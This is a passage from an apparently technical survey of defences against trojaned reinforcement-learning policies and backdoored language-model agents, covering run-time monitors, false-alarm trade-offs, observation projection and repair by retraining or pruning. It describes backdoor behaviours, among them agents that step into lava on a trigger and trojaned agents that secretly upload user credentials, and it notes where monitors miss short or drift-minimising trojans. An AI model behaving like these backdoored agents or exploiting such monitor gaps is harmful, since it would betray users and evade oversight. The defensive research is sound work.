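A monitor can also look for actions that would be unlikely in clean play. The suspect policy's own probabilities are no help with this, because a triggered policy considers the harmful action likely. The defender needs a separate model of clean play that gives each action a probability p̂ in the current state, and can then add up the surprise:

$$g_t=-\sum_{i\le t}\ln \hat p(a_i\mid s_i)$$

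Suppose the model gives each ordinary action on the lava grid a probability of 0.8 and stepping into lava a probability of 0.001. Ten ordinary actions add 2.2 to the total negative log-probability, while a single step into lava adds 6.9. The monitor can calculate this before the agent acts, so it could still block the step. In a long episode, ordinary actions alone would eventually push the total over any fixed threshold, so the sum should cover only recent steps.

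BehaviorGuard uses a simpler comparison that ignores the state. Yu and colleagues record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's probability over clean runs. At each later step, they calculate a drift score from the current probabilities p:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a Pong agent normally stays still with probability 0.5 and moves up or down with probability 0.25 each, and all three standard deviations are 0.2. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a score of 0.19. If the agent becomes certain that it should move up, the score is 10.9.

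But a clean agent is also certain when the ball is clearly heading upwards, and it gets the same score. Yu and colleagues therefore look for persistent drift. A step is suspicious if its score exceeds 95% of clean scores, and BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five suspicious steps in a row, so it would not stop a trojan that does its damage in four steps.

BehaviorGuard judges a whole run by combining the average drift score with the share of steps that have unusual scores. Its AUC was above 0.90 on four Atari games. For the BackdooRL robots, Yu and colleagues added a measure of how abruptly the drift changes between steps, and tested the detector on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes, compared with 45% to 52% without the added measure. These figures are hard to interpret because the published formula requires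 a list of actions with probabilities, while the robots choose continuous values. Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work for part of the method.

Yu and colleagues also report that trojaned policies have unusual drift scores even without the trigger. The scores were more spread out than a clean policy's in Breakout and more concentrated in the sumo game. If the clean statistics in the experiments came from separate clean policies, some of the alarms may reflect the trojaned policy's general behaviour rather than the trigger. A buyer has only the suspect policy to calibrate with, so the baseline would already include that behaviour. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested trojans trained to keep the drift small.

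Output probabilities may be less informative for language-model agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared the probabilities of the attacker's target words in clean and triggered runs and found only small, inconsistent differences, even when the attack worked. The harmful effects can appear late and be mixed with ordinary reasoning and tool results.

If the trigger is behavioural and the defender has already found some versions of it, the monitor can check the opponent's actions instead. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen et al.) tests whether each action falls in a region around a known trigger action. This can raise an alarm before the trigger sequence is complete, but only for triggers that the earlier search found.

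### Gaps between predicted and received reward

A value function makes a prediction that the monitor can check at every step. If V is accurate, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state should equal the value of the current state on average. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The agent beside the gap in the lava had a V of 0.72. If it steps into the lava, it earns nothing and the episode ends, so δ is −0.72. That is a large discrepancy, but it raises the alarm only after the agent has stepped into the lava.

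The trigger may also change the value estimate before the agent acts. In the two-action example from Rathbun and colleagues, the estimate fell sharply under the fixed-reward and SleeperNets attacks, and a monitor that checks for sudden changes in either direction would detect the drop. The inception attack raised the estimate by only 1, which would probably look ordinary. Like BIRD, such a monitor needs the value network that was trained with the trojan.

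The Bellman deviation test is the closest worked-out theory, though it concerns a different attack. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who intercepts the signals between an agent and the machine it controls. The attacker first observes the machine to learn how it behaves, then sends the agent invented feedback while steering the machine towards disaster.

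The agent has learned a Q-function, Q̂, with an error of at most ε. For every state i and action j, the test averages the gap between prediction and outcome over all n visits:

$$\bar d_{i,j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q(i,j)-r_k-\gamma\hat V(s'_k)\Big]$$

where s′ is the state that followed and V̂ is the highest Q̂ available there. Without an attack, random variation averages out and only the errors in Q̂ remain. The first term is off by at most ε and the last by at most γε, so the average settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero. The test declares an attack if any average lies further out.

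Invented feedback follows the attacker's imperfect model of the machine. Let Φ be the smallest change that the model's errors make to the expected outcome of any state and action. During an attack, the average settles at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε from zero, so the test is reliable in the long run if

$$\Phi>2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

If the attacker is active for only a fraction ν of the time, νΦ has to exceed the same limit.

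Rani and Franceschetti simulated a random walk over 11 positions, with γ = 0.4 and a reward that falls from 5 in the middle to 0 at the ends. The agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker for 1,000. The largest average exceeded the limit only when there was an attack. In repeated trials with other training times, the training the agent needed grew in proportion to the attacker's.

The condition on ν shows why averaging is a poor way to detect rare triggers. With ε = 0.1, Φ must exceed 0.28 if the attack is constant and 2.8 if it is active 10% of the time. If it is active in one episode out of 200, Φ must exceed 56, which is impossible in this environment because no return can be higher than 5/(1 − 0.4), or about 8.3.

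Rani and Franceschetti did not test trojaned policies, and their test could miss a trojan even if the trigger were always present, because it compares the outcome with the value of the action the agent took. An accurate Q-function gives stepping into lava a value of 0, and the agent then receives 0, so there is no deviation. To detect the trojan, the monitor has to compare the outcome with the state value V, which reflects how the agent usually acts. The theory fits better when an attacker triggers the trojan by altering the sensor signal, since the observations may then no longer follow the environment's real behaviour.

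### False alarms and delay

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 clean steps, and the steps are independent, the share of clean 1,000-step episodes with at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.63$$

To bring this down to 1%, the monitor would have to average no more than one false alarm per 100,000 steps. The defender would need several hundred thousand clean steps to verify that rate.

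Tests on language-model agents show the same effect over much shorter runs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that check tool outputs for hidden instructions. One detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless outputs and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. A third had almost the same rate per output, 29.5%, but would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. The margins of error overlap, so this difference could be due to chance, but the third detector's false alarms may also have been more concentrated in the same tasks.

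Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table is for a hypothetical monitor that raises an alarm on 0.1% of clean steps and 80% of triggered steps. In the "clustered" column, a false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time, while the overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%.

| Alarms required in a row | Clean episodes flagged, independent steps | Clean episodes flagged, clustered alarms | Average steps to detect the trigger |
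|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 15% | 2.8 |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 12% | 4.8 |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 8% | 10.3 |

If alarms are independent from step to step, requiring a second one almost eliminates false flags on clean episodes and delays detection by about 1.5 steps. If alarms cluster, requiring five still flags 8% of clean episodes, and detection takes eight times as long as with one. Clustering is likely in practice because consecutive frames of a game are similar. On the lava grid, where the cross was in view for about three steps, a rule that requires five alarms would usually be too slow.

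BehaviorGuard's default settings depend heavily on this assumption. Its threshold marks 5% of clean steps as suspicious. Five suspicious steps in a row would occur in about 0.03% of clean 1,000-step episodes if steps were independent, but in 98% if each suspicious step were followed by another 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the rule raises an alarm in clean play. However, Atari scores without the trigger did not fall when they switched the defence on, so false alarms were either rare or mostly harmless.

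A higher threshold involves a similar trade-off. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of language-model agents with compromised tools. The tools insert fragments of an encrypted program into their outputs, and another program assembles and runs it after the agents finish. The backdoor is in the tools rather than the models, but the detector still works during the run, estimating the probability of an attack at each step from the run so far. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 99.1% of successful attacks, typically at step 8 of runs that averaged 14 steps. With a threshold of 0.9, it caught 86.0%, typically at step 11. False alarms fell from 0.4% to 0.2% on runs without fragments, and from 30.7% to 7.1% on runs where the attack began but failed, though an operator might well want an alarm in those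 runs too.

Detectors that learn only from clean runs, as the activation detector does, may perform poorly. In the same study, three standard outlier detectors trained this way never reached an AUC of 0.7. Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging over the whole run, which diluted a signal present in only one or two steps.

### Monitors for language-model agents

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning, so a monitor can also compare that reasoning with their actions. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the suspect agent's own model to check whether each action matches the thought before it. After the task, the model reconstructs the user's instruction from those thoughts and compares it with the real one. On database tasks, between 2% and 33% of attacks escaped detection, with false alarm rates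 of 5% to 10%. On shopping tasks, 10% to 48% escaped. The method is less reliable when the harm fits the request, for example when a user asks for sneakers and the trojaned agent always buys Adidas. The second check also comes too late to prevent a deletion. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) instead inspects each tool call before it runs. Its trojaned agents upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026, without mentioning it in their replies. A small classifier screens every call, and a language model reviews the ones it rates as critical. In a test on 10,007 calls, the two together caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. All the malicious calls used the same upload command, so the test shows little about other kinds of harm. Even at 1.73%, a task with 40 independent calls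 would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm.

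## Cleaning observations and replacing actions at run time

An alarm only helps if there is a safe way to respond to it, and a human driver is not always available to take over. Some defences therefore respond automatically, by changing either the observation before it reaches the policy or the action the policy chooses. They do not change the policy's weights, so they suit a buyer who cannot retrain the policy or can only query it.

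### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the projection that failed to remove the missing-tile trigger in Breakout. The method assumes that clean observations vary in only some of the possible ways. In Breakout, the ball, the paddle and the tiles change, while much of the frame stays the same. If a trigger changes something that doesn't change in normal play, a defender can remove it without knowing what it looks like.

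The defender runs the policy in a clean environment, collects n observations, subtracts their mean μ, and puts the results in the columns of a matrix S. Singular value decomposition then factors this matrix:

$$S=U\Lambda V^{\top}$$

The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much the observations vary along them. (V is only part of the factorisation here, not the value function.) The defender keeps the first d directions, which span the safe subspace E, and replaces every later observation s with

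$$\hat s=\mu+U_dU_d^{\top}(s-\mu)$$

This keeps the part of the observation that lies in E and discards the part at right angles to it.

Suppose each observation has two numbers, and the clean observations are (4, 3), (−4, −3), (−0.06, 0.08) and (0.06, −0.08). Their mean is zero. The main direction is (0.8, 0.6), with a variance of 12.5, and the variance at right angles to it is 0.005. The defender sets d = 1, which keeps only the main direction.

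If the true observation is (4, 3), a trigger of (−1.2, 1.6) changes it to (2.8, 4.6). The component of the changed observation along the main direction is 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 5, so the projection returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which removes the trigger completely. A trigger of (0, 2) changes the observation to (4, 5), which projects to (4.96, 3.72). The projection therefore reduces this trigger, which has length 2, to an error of length 1.2.

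The projection also alters clean observations. It moves (−0.06, 0.08) to (0, 0), which loses a small detail that the policy may need. In Breakout, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, so it contributes little to the variance, but the agent can't play without seeing it.

### What "provable" covers

Bharti and colleagues use a small example to show how much damage one triggered step can do. An agent starts in a state with two actions. Going right earns a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going left earns nothing immediately but 1 at every later step, for a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ), or 99 if γ is 0.99. All the normal states lie on a horizontal line. The attacker shifts the agent's first observation upwards, to a point where the trojaned policy goes right, and the agent cannot recover even if the trigger never appears again. Projecting the observation onto the horizontal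 line removes the shift, so the agent goes left.

Their theorem compares V*, the best possible expected return, with the expected return of the projected policy while the attacker is using the trigger:

$$V^*-V_{\text{projected}}\ \le\ \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i}\ +\ \varepsilon$$

Here D is how many numbers an observation contains, λ with subscript i is the variance of clean observations along direction i, and L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. The square root measures what the projection discards from clean observations. The error ε arises because the defender has to estimate the safe subspace from a limited sample. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

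$$n\ \ge\ \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lambda_1^2}{(\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1})^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\left(D+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

where B limits the average size of the observations under attack, K describes how often clean observations take extreme values, and C is a constant.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Clean observations stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace and rarely take extreme values.
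- The policy's action probabilities change smoothly, with the limit L. The policy also acts optimally in every state that occurs in clean play.
- The trigger lies entirely at right angles to the safe subspace.

The proof splits the lost return into the loss from projecting clean observations, the effect of the trigger on the projected policy, and the error in estimating the subspace. It depends mainly on the assumption that the trigger is at right angles to E. The trigger's effect is then exactly zero, because adding it to an observation does not change the projection onto E.

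Under that assumption, the guarantee holds whatever the trojan makes the agent do, even if the attacker adapts the trigger to everything that has happened so far. But a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot check whether it lies outside the safe subspace. The theorem also does not cover behavioural triggers, because these are moves the opponent actually makes. Guo and Huang list the projection among the defences that work only against triggers added to observations.

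The numbers in the bound are also far from practical. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can have a return above 100. In the two-number example with L = 1, the first term of the bound is 10,000 × √0.005, or about 707, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. For Breakout, where D is 28,224, allowing an error of 10 makes the factor D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) about 28 billion samples, before multiplying by d and the other terms. The experiments used at most 36,864 samples, so their success is evidence for the method but does not follow from the theorem.

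### The original Atari tests

Bharti and colleagues tested the projection on two games. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads the game's memory instead of the screen, each observation is 32 bytes. One of them is always 0 in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The trojaned agent then walks up to its opponent and lets itself be hit. In Breakout, each observation is a stack of four 84×84 frames. The trigger is a 6×6 square near the top left, and it makes the trojaned agent stop moving.

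With enough clean samples, the projection restored normal performance in both games. The tests used up to 24 samples for Boxing and up to 36,864 for Breakout, and each result is an average over four trials of five episodes. To keep the samples independent, the team took only one from each episode, which for Breakout would mean playing tens of thousands of games. They found that taking multiple samples from each episode also worked with about twice as many samples, and this is far easier to arrange.

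If d, the number of directions kept, is too small, the projection removes parts of the game, and if d is too large, it leaves the trigger in. Scores fell in both cases. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰, which gave 24 directions out of 32 for Boxing and about 20,000 out of 28,224 for Breakout.

With such a low threshold, the projection removes only directions in which clean observations hardly vary. In Boxing, a defender could get the same protection by setting the unused byte back to 0. The Breakout trigger is probably also in a place that changes little in normal play, and such triggers are the easiest for the method to remove.

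### Why later tests disagree

Two other teams used the projection as a baseline for their own defences. *BIRD* tested it over 1,000 games with the trigger in every frame, while *Plan2Cleanse* showed the trigger less often.

| Study and game | Clean, undefended | Clean, projected | Triggered, undefended | Triggered, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, Breakout | 298 | 142 | 8 | 140 |
| BIRD, Space Invaders | 610 | 238 | 19 | 325 |
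| BIRD, Qbert | 13,488 | 4,941 | 150 | 6,180 |
| BIRD, Seaquest | 1,719 | 932 | 146 | 853 |
| Plan2Cleanse, Breakout | 22.93 | 21.46 | 16.25 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse, Pong | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

In the BIRD study, the projected Breakout agent scored about the same with the trigger as without it, so the projection seems to have removed the trigger. But the agent also lost more than half of its clean score. The BIRD study suggests that the method may sometimes project a clean frame onto the wrong clean frame. In the Plan2Cleanse study, the agent kept 94% of its clean score. This difference can't be due to how often the trigger appeared, because the BIRD agent also lost score in games without a trigger.

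The length of the games is a more likely explanation, because short games could hide most of the damage. Plan2Cleanse stopped Breakout after 550 steps, when an undefended agent had scored about 23 points. At that pace, the undefended agent's score of 298 would take about 7,100 steps and the projected agent's 142 about 3,400. Suppose these are the average lengths of their full games, both agents score at the same pace, and each agent's games have a constant chance of ending at every step. Stopping at 550 steps would then leave the projected agent with 96% of the undefended agent's score.

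Observations from short games may also be easier to project, since most of the tiles are still in place and fewer directions may be enough. Plan2Cleanse gave the method 12,000 clean steps, which can support at most 12,000 directions, well below the 20,000 that Bharti and colleagues used. The main text of the BIRD study does not give the number of samples or directions, so a poor choice of d could be another reason for the low scores there.

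In the Plan2Cleanse results, the projected agent has exactly the same average score and spread with and without the trigger. This could happen if the projection removed the trigger completely and both tests used the same random seeds. But BIRD's scores are also identical in the two conditions (19.90 in Breakout), although BIRD leaves the trigger in the frame. Plan2Cleanse may have reported the results of one test twice.

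BIRD reports that the projection took at least twice as long to run as its own method, and Vyas and colleagues needed several days for it, longer than it took to train the agent. The decomposition takes on the order of D³ operations, or about 2 × 10¹³ for Breakout, and projecting a single frame takes around 800 million operations.

### Triggers that overlap with normal signals

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the projection to a program that controls a mobile phone network. Each observation contains eight signal measurements at each of 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total, and the projection keeps 20 directions. The attacker makes the signals look worse than they are, for example by lowering the reported data rate, and the trojaned policy responds by degrading the service.

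In the main experiment, the researchers kept only the part of this trigger that lies at right angles to the safe subspace. The projection then recovered all of the lost return, as the theorem would lead one to expect. They also tested the whole trigger, and measured how much of it lies outside the safe subspace:

$$\eta=\frac{\lVert\text{part of the trigger outside }E\rVert}{\lVert\text{whole trigger}\rVert}$$

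For the trigger (0, 2) in the earlier example, η is 1.6/2, or 80%. The projection leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the trigger's original length, not 20%. The table shows the same calculation for the four attacks. BadRL poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most, and Q-Incept is the inception attack of Rathbun and colleagues.

| Attack | Outside the safe subspace (η) | Length that survives | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
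|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% | 100% |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation, here to 24 numbers, and rebuilds it. The researchers trained one only on clean observations. Unlike the projection, it can learn curved relationships between signals, such as how the data rate usually changes with signal strength. A trigger that breaks such a relationship can disappear when the network rebuilds the observation, even if each signal stays within its normal range.

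These recovery rates may exaggerate how useful both methods are. The policy can only maintain the service or degrade it, and the reward penalises degrading it in every state, so maintaining it is apparently always the right action. A filter that erased nearly all the information in the observation could therefore still do well. That would explain why the projection also recovered all of the lost return when the researchers gave it only eight clean observations, which can define at most seven directions around their mean. The test shows that cleaning the observation can stop the harmful action, but not that the policy can still do a task that depends on the observation's details.

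The defender needs clean data to find the safe subspace. In another experiment, when a tenth of the data used for this step contained the trigger, recovery from the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to 0%. The trigger had become one of the main sources of variation in the observations, so the projection kept it.

### Predicting the next observation

An observation can look normal on its own but make no sense given what came before it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, use this to detect and replace triggered observations. They train a second network T, called a surrogate, on clean runs to predict the next observation from the previous observation and the agent's action. If the observation that arrives is too far from the prediction,

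$$\lVert T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})-s_t\rVert_2>H$$

the policy receives the prediction instead.

Suppose a cart is at position 2.0 and the surrogate predicts that it will move to 2.5, but it actually moves to 2.6. If H is 0.3, a reading of 2.6 is close enough to the prediction, so the policy receives it unchanged. If a trigger adds 1 to the observation, the reading of 3.6 is 1.1 away from the prediction, so the policy receives 2.5 instead. This removes the trigger but leaves an error of 0.1. If the next observation is also triggered, the surrogate has to predict from 2.5 instead of 2.6, and the errors can build up.

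Even a small error can change the policy's action, so the training objective has a second term that compares actions:

$$\min_T\ \lVert s_t-T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\rVert_2+\lVert a_t-\pi(T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}))\rVert_2$$

Chen, Gong and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, at two points in the robot's training. They trained the surrogate on 50,000 clean samples. The trigger appeared in either one or two of every 20 steps.

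| Condition | Return after 500,000 training steps | Return after 800,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One triggered step, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
| One triggered step, surrogate trained on observations | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One triggered step, surrogate trained on both terms | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two triggered steps, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two triggered steps, surrogate trained on observations | 113 | 679 |
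| Two triggered steps, surrogate trained on both terms | 1,341 | 3,085 |

The second term makes a large difference when the trigger lasts two steps. In the 500,000-step agent, it reduced the average error in the action from 0.35 to 0.08, although the error in the predicted observation rose from 0.17 to 0.31. The error in the action matters more for control.

The abstract reports an average loss of 1.41% under attack. This figure covers all four tests of the full method, and in two of them the agent scored higher than the untriggered agent. In the worst case, the agent lost 12% of its return.

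The experiments do not show what happens when a trigger stays in view. With a patch in every frame, as in the BIRD tests, the surrogate would have to work from its own predictions for the whole game. A trigger smaller than H would not be removed, and the surrogate would then base its next prediction partly on it.

However, this approach might catch some triggers that the projection misses. A tile in Breakout should disappear only when the ball hits it, so a good surrogate could help detect one that vanishes without being hit. This would be harder than predicting Hopper's movements, because a missing tile changes only a few pixels, and that change could be smaller than the surrogate's ordinary errors. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, comparing the policy's actions on the predicted and received frames rather than the frames themselves. The method also offers little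 protection against triggers that are really present, such as a lava cross on the grid or an opponent's movements, since replacing those observations would hide something the agent needs to see.

### Choosing another action

Plan2Cleanse leaves the observation unchanged and replaces the agent's action. When the opponent makes a move close to one that the earlier trigger search found, a short tree search looks for a better response:

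1. Simulate the action that the trojaned policy has chosen and the next few steps of the game.
2. Repeat the simulation many times, adding random noise to the agent's actions in the early steps and then letting the policy continue without noise.
3. Take the first action of the simulated run with the highest return.

The original action is always among the candidates, so the search replaces it only if another action does better in the simulation. If the opponent makes no dangerous move, the policy plays as usual.

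In Run-To-Goal with humanoids, the trojaned agent won 34.7% of games against an opponent using the trigger. Replanning raised this to 53.3%, while retraining the agent with PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. With ants, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for replanning. In the simulated phone network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the clean policy's 12.1.

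The humanoid result is higher than a clean agent's 47.0% win rate against the same opponent. Removing a trojan should not make an agent better than a clean one, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which could help any agent. Giving the clean agent the same planner would separate the effect of planning from the effect of removing the trojan.

The ant result may be lower because the planner looks only four or five steps ahead. A humanoid can fall within a few steps, but ants lose much more slowly, so a bad action may not look worse than a good one within that span. The search also stays close to the trojaned policy's actions because the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If one joint needs a setting 0.5 higher than the policy chose, the noise would be large enough about once in 3.5 million tries.

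On Atari, replanning restored most of the lost performance, but less reliably for larger triggers. In Pong, where a score of 1 means winning every point, the triggered agent scored 0.99 with a 3×3 square, 0.95 with a 4×4 and 0.75 with a 5×5. Clean scores did not change because the planner stayed inactive.

### The cost of planning during play

Replanning one robot action takes about 500 simulations of four steps each, or 2,000 simulated steps. The PolicyCleanse retraining in the same study used 50,000 recorded steps, so replanning uses more steps than retraining after about 25 actions.

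In the phone network, a decision takes only about 50 simulated steps and an average of 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The network's control cycle ranges from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so this is too slow for the fastest cycles, although Chen and colleagues describe it as well within the control cycle. If each simulated step took the same time for a robot, a decision would take about a second, and a humanoid could already have fallen by then.

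The defender also needs a simulator that can start from the current state of the game and predict how the opponent will respond. Plan2Cleanse argues that a rough simulator is enough because the search only compares short runs. That is plausible for predicting a fall, but a self-driving car would need good predictions of what the surrounding drivers will do.

Replanning also cannot protect against triggers that the earlier search missed or stop the opponent from completing a trigger. If the policy has a memory, as in BackdooRL, it may keep taking actions that make it fail after the opponent resumes normal play. By then, Plan2Cleanse would have returned control to the policy.

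## Repairing a trojaned policy by retraining, unlearning and pruning

Filters and planners leave the trojan in the policy, so they have to keep working for as long as the agent is in use. A repair instead changes the policy's weights. It succeeds if it brings the return with the planted trigger up to the normal level without lowering the return in clean play. If R is a return before the repair and R′ is the same return afterwards, then

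$$\text{recovery}=\frac{R'_{\text{trig}}-R_{\text{trig}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{trig}}},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{R'_{\text{clean}}}{R_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose the trigger cuts a Breakout agent's return from 298 to 8. A repair that raises the triggered return to 153 has a recovery of 0.5.

TrojAI combined two similar ratios into a single score for image classifiers and language models. Reese and colleagues multiplied the share of successful attacks the repair prevents by the share of normal accuracy it keeps. With this score, a lava agent that learned to stand still would get 0, whereas averaging the two ratios would give it 0.5.

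### Fine-tuning in a clean environment

The simplest repair is to train the agent a little longer in a clean environment. Up to a constant factor, policy gradient methods change the weights in the direction

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where ρ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s and A is the advantage, Q − V. In a clean environment, ρ is 0 for every triggered observation, so these observations contribute nothing. The agent's response to the trigger can change only as a side effect, because the same weights also handle clean observations.

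Some weights may not change at all. Suppose a policy on the lava grid gives stepping forward a score of

$$z=2x_2-3x_1+10x_3$$

where x₁ is 1 if there is lava ahead, x₂ is 1 if the goal lies in that direction, and x₃ is 1 if the trigger patch is in view. The derivative of z with respect to the last weight is x₃, which is 0 in every clean observation. Unless the training method also shrinks unused weights, this one will still be 10 after a million clean steps, and the patch will still send the agent into the lava.

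In Chen and colleagues' BIRD experiments, fine-tuning raised the Breakout return under the trigger only from 8.0 to 10.6. The clean return rose from 298 to 317, so the training improved the policy but hardly affected the trojan. Across all nine scenarios, recovery never exceeded about 0.07.

Further training had somewhat larger effects in other tests. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) fine-tuned a trojaned game agent against normal players, which lowered the trigger's success rate by only 5%. *UNIDOOR* (2025) trained trojaned agents for another million steps on Acrobot and five million on Pendulum, two simple control tasks. The trigger's success rate fell gradually but never reached zero. Adjusting the learning rate during this training reduced the success rate less and damaged normal performance.

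Clean fine-tuning can work better on a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next so that an agent can train on the predictions. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, planted a trigger that made such models predict a reversed velocity for simulated robots. Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the error for two robots and, for a third, reduced it to the level of a model that had never seen the trigger. But agents trained in the fine-tuned models did worse in normal conditions, where the score on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, fell from 34.5 to 24.4. The trojan came from a few thousand altered steps among about a million clean ones, so it may have been easier to overwrite than a trojan in a policy.

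He and Zhang's own method calculates the repair directly. In its simplest form, it replaces a layer's weights W with WΠ, where Π projects onto the directions in which clean inputs vary. In the lava example, this would set the weight of 10 to 0. The method resembles Bharti and colleagues' safe-subspace projection, except that the defender projects the weights once instead of projecting every observation. He and Zhang's repair left the HalfCheetah score at 36.3, but it requires recordings that contain the trigger and statistics saved during the original training, and a buyer will rarely have either.

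### Correcting the agent's failures

PolicyCleanse shows the agent what it should have done. Its search for opponent behaviour that makes the agent collapse leaves the defender with many recordings of failures. Guo and colleagues return the simulator to the recorded state at each step n and look for the action that leads to the best result from there:

$$\hat a^{(n)}=\arg\max_{a^{(n)}}\ \sum_{t=n}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_T^{(t)}$$

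A defender can repair a trojaned policy by replacing recorded actions with corrected ones, then training the policy to imitate the corrected episodes mixed with normal ones. A clean agent for the same game can supply the corrected actions, but a defender who has one has little reason to repair the trojaned agent.

Suppose a humanoid starts to lean at step 12 and hits the ground at step 30. The corrected action at step 12 restores its balance, but the correction at step 20 still starts from the recorded position, with the robot halfway to the ground. The agent practises recovering from bad positions, which is useful if its first correction is imperfect. However, the recording does not contain the positions that would follow a successful correction at step 12, so in those positions the agent has to rely on what it learned from normal episodes.

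Guo and colleagues compared this repair with a fine-tuning method that Wang and colleagues had proposed for BackdooRL, using the same number of samples for both. PolicyCleanse's win rate was at least 3% higher in every game, though a 3% margin is modest. Both methods greatly improved the win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass and in Run-To-Goal with ants. In the BIRD tests, however, fine-tuning had almost no effect in these games, possibly because the teams fine-tuned on different data.

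The number of restored triggers also affects the repair. For humanoids, Guo and colleagues mixed the corrected episodes with 100,000 normal ones, and 1,500 restored triggers were enough for the best result. For ants, they used 10,000 normal episodes, and the repaired agent did worse with more than 1,000 triggers. At 1,000 triggers, corrected episodes made up about 9% of the ants' training data, compared with 1.5% for the humanoids at 1,500. The ants may have done worse because of this higher share rather than the number of triggers itself. A test that also varied the number of normal episodes would separate the two explanations.

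The repair takes about two hours per agent but can leave much of the damage in place. In the *Plan2Cleanse* comparison, recovery for the humanoids was only about 0.4 relative to a clean agent.

### Resetting the neurons behind the response

BIRD restores a trigger from the agent's value estimates, and this restored trigger may differ from the planted one in shape and size. Chen and colleagues first tried adding the restored trigger to the agent's observations and retraining with the true rewards. The agent learned to resist the restored trigger but remained vulnerable to the planted one. Varying the restored trigger with random noise helped only when the two triggers were already very similar. The agent's performance without a trigger also often fell.

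They then suggested that the two triggers might work through some of the same neurons. On this view, a trojan is a shortcut through the network from the trigger to the harmful action, and any pattern that causes the action probably uses part of that shortcut. They compared the neurons most active under each trigger and found a large overlap.

The repair therefore begins by running the policy with the restored trigger and setting the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero. The whole network then retrains on a mixture of clean and triggered observations, with a limit on how much it may change its behaviour on the clean ones. The limit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

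$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and retraining changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. BIRD looks for the new policy π with the highest return η under the restored trigger Δ, while keeping it close to the old policy π′ on clean observations:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \eta(\pi,\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

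The table gives clean results and results with the planted trigger in every observation. The Atari figures are returns and the others are win rates.

| Scenario | Triggered, before | Triggered, fine-tuned | Triggered, BIRD | Clean, before | Clean, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.0 | 10.6 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 21 | 543 | 610 | 529 |
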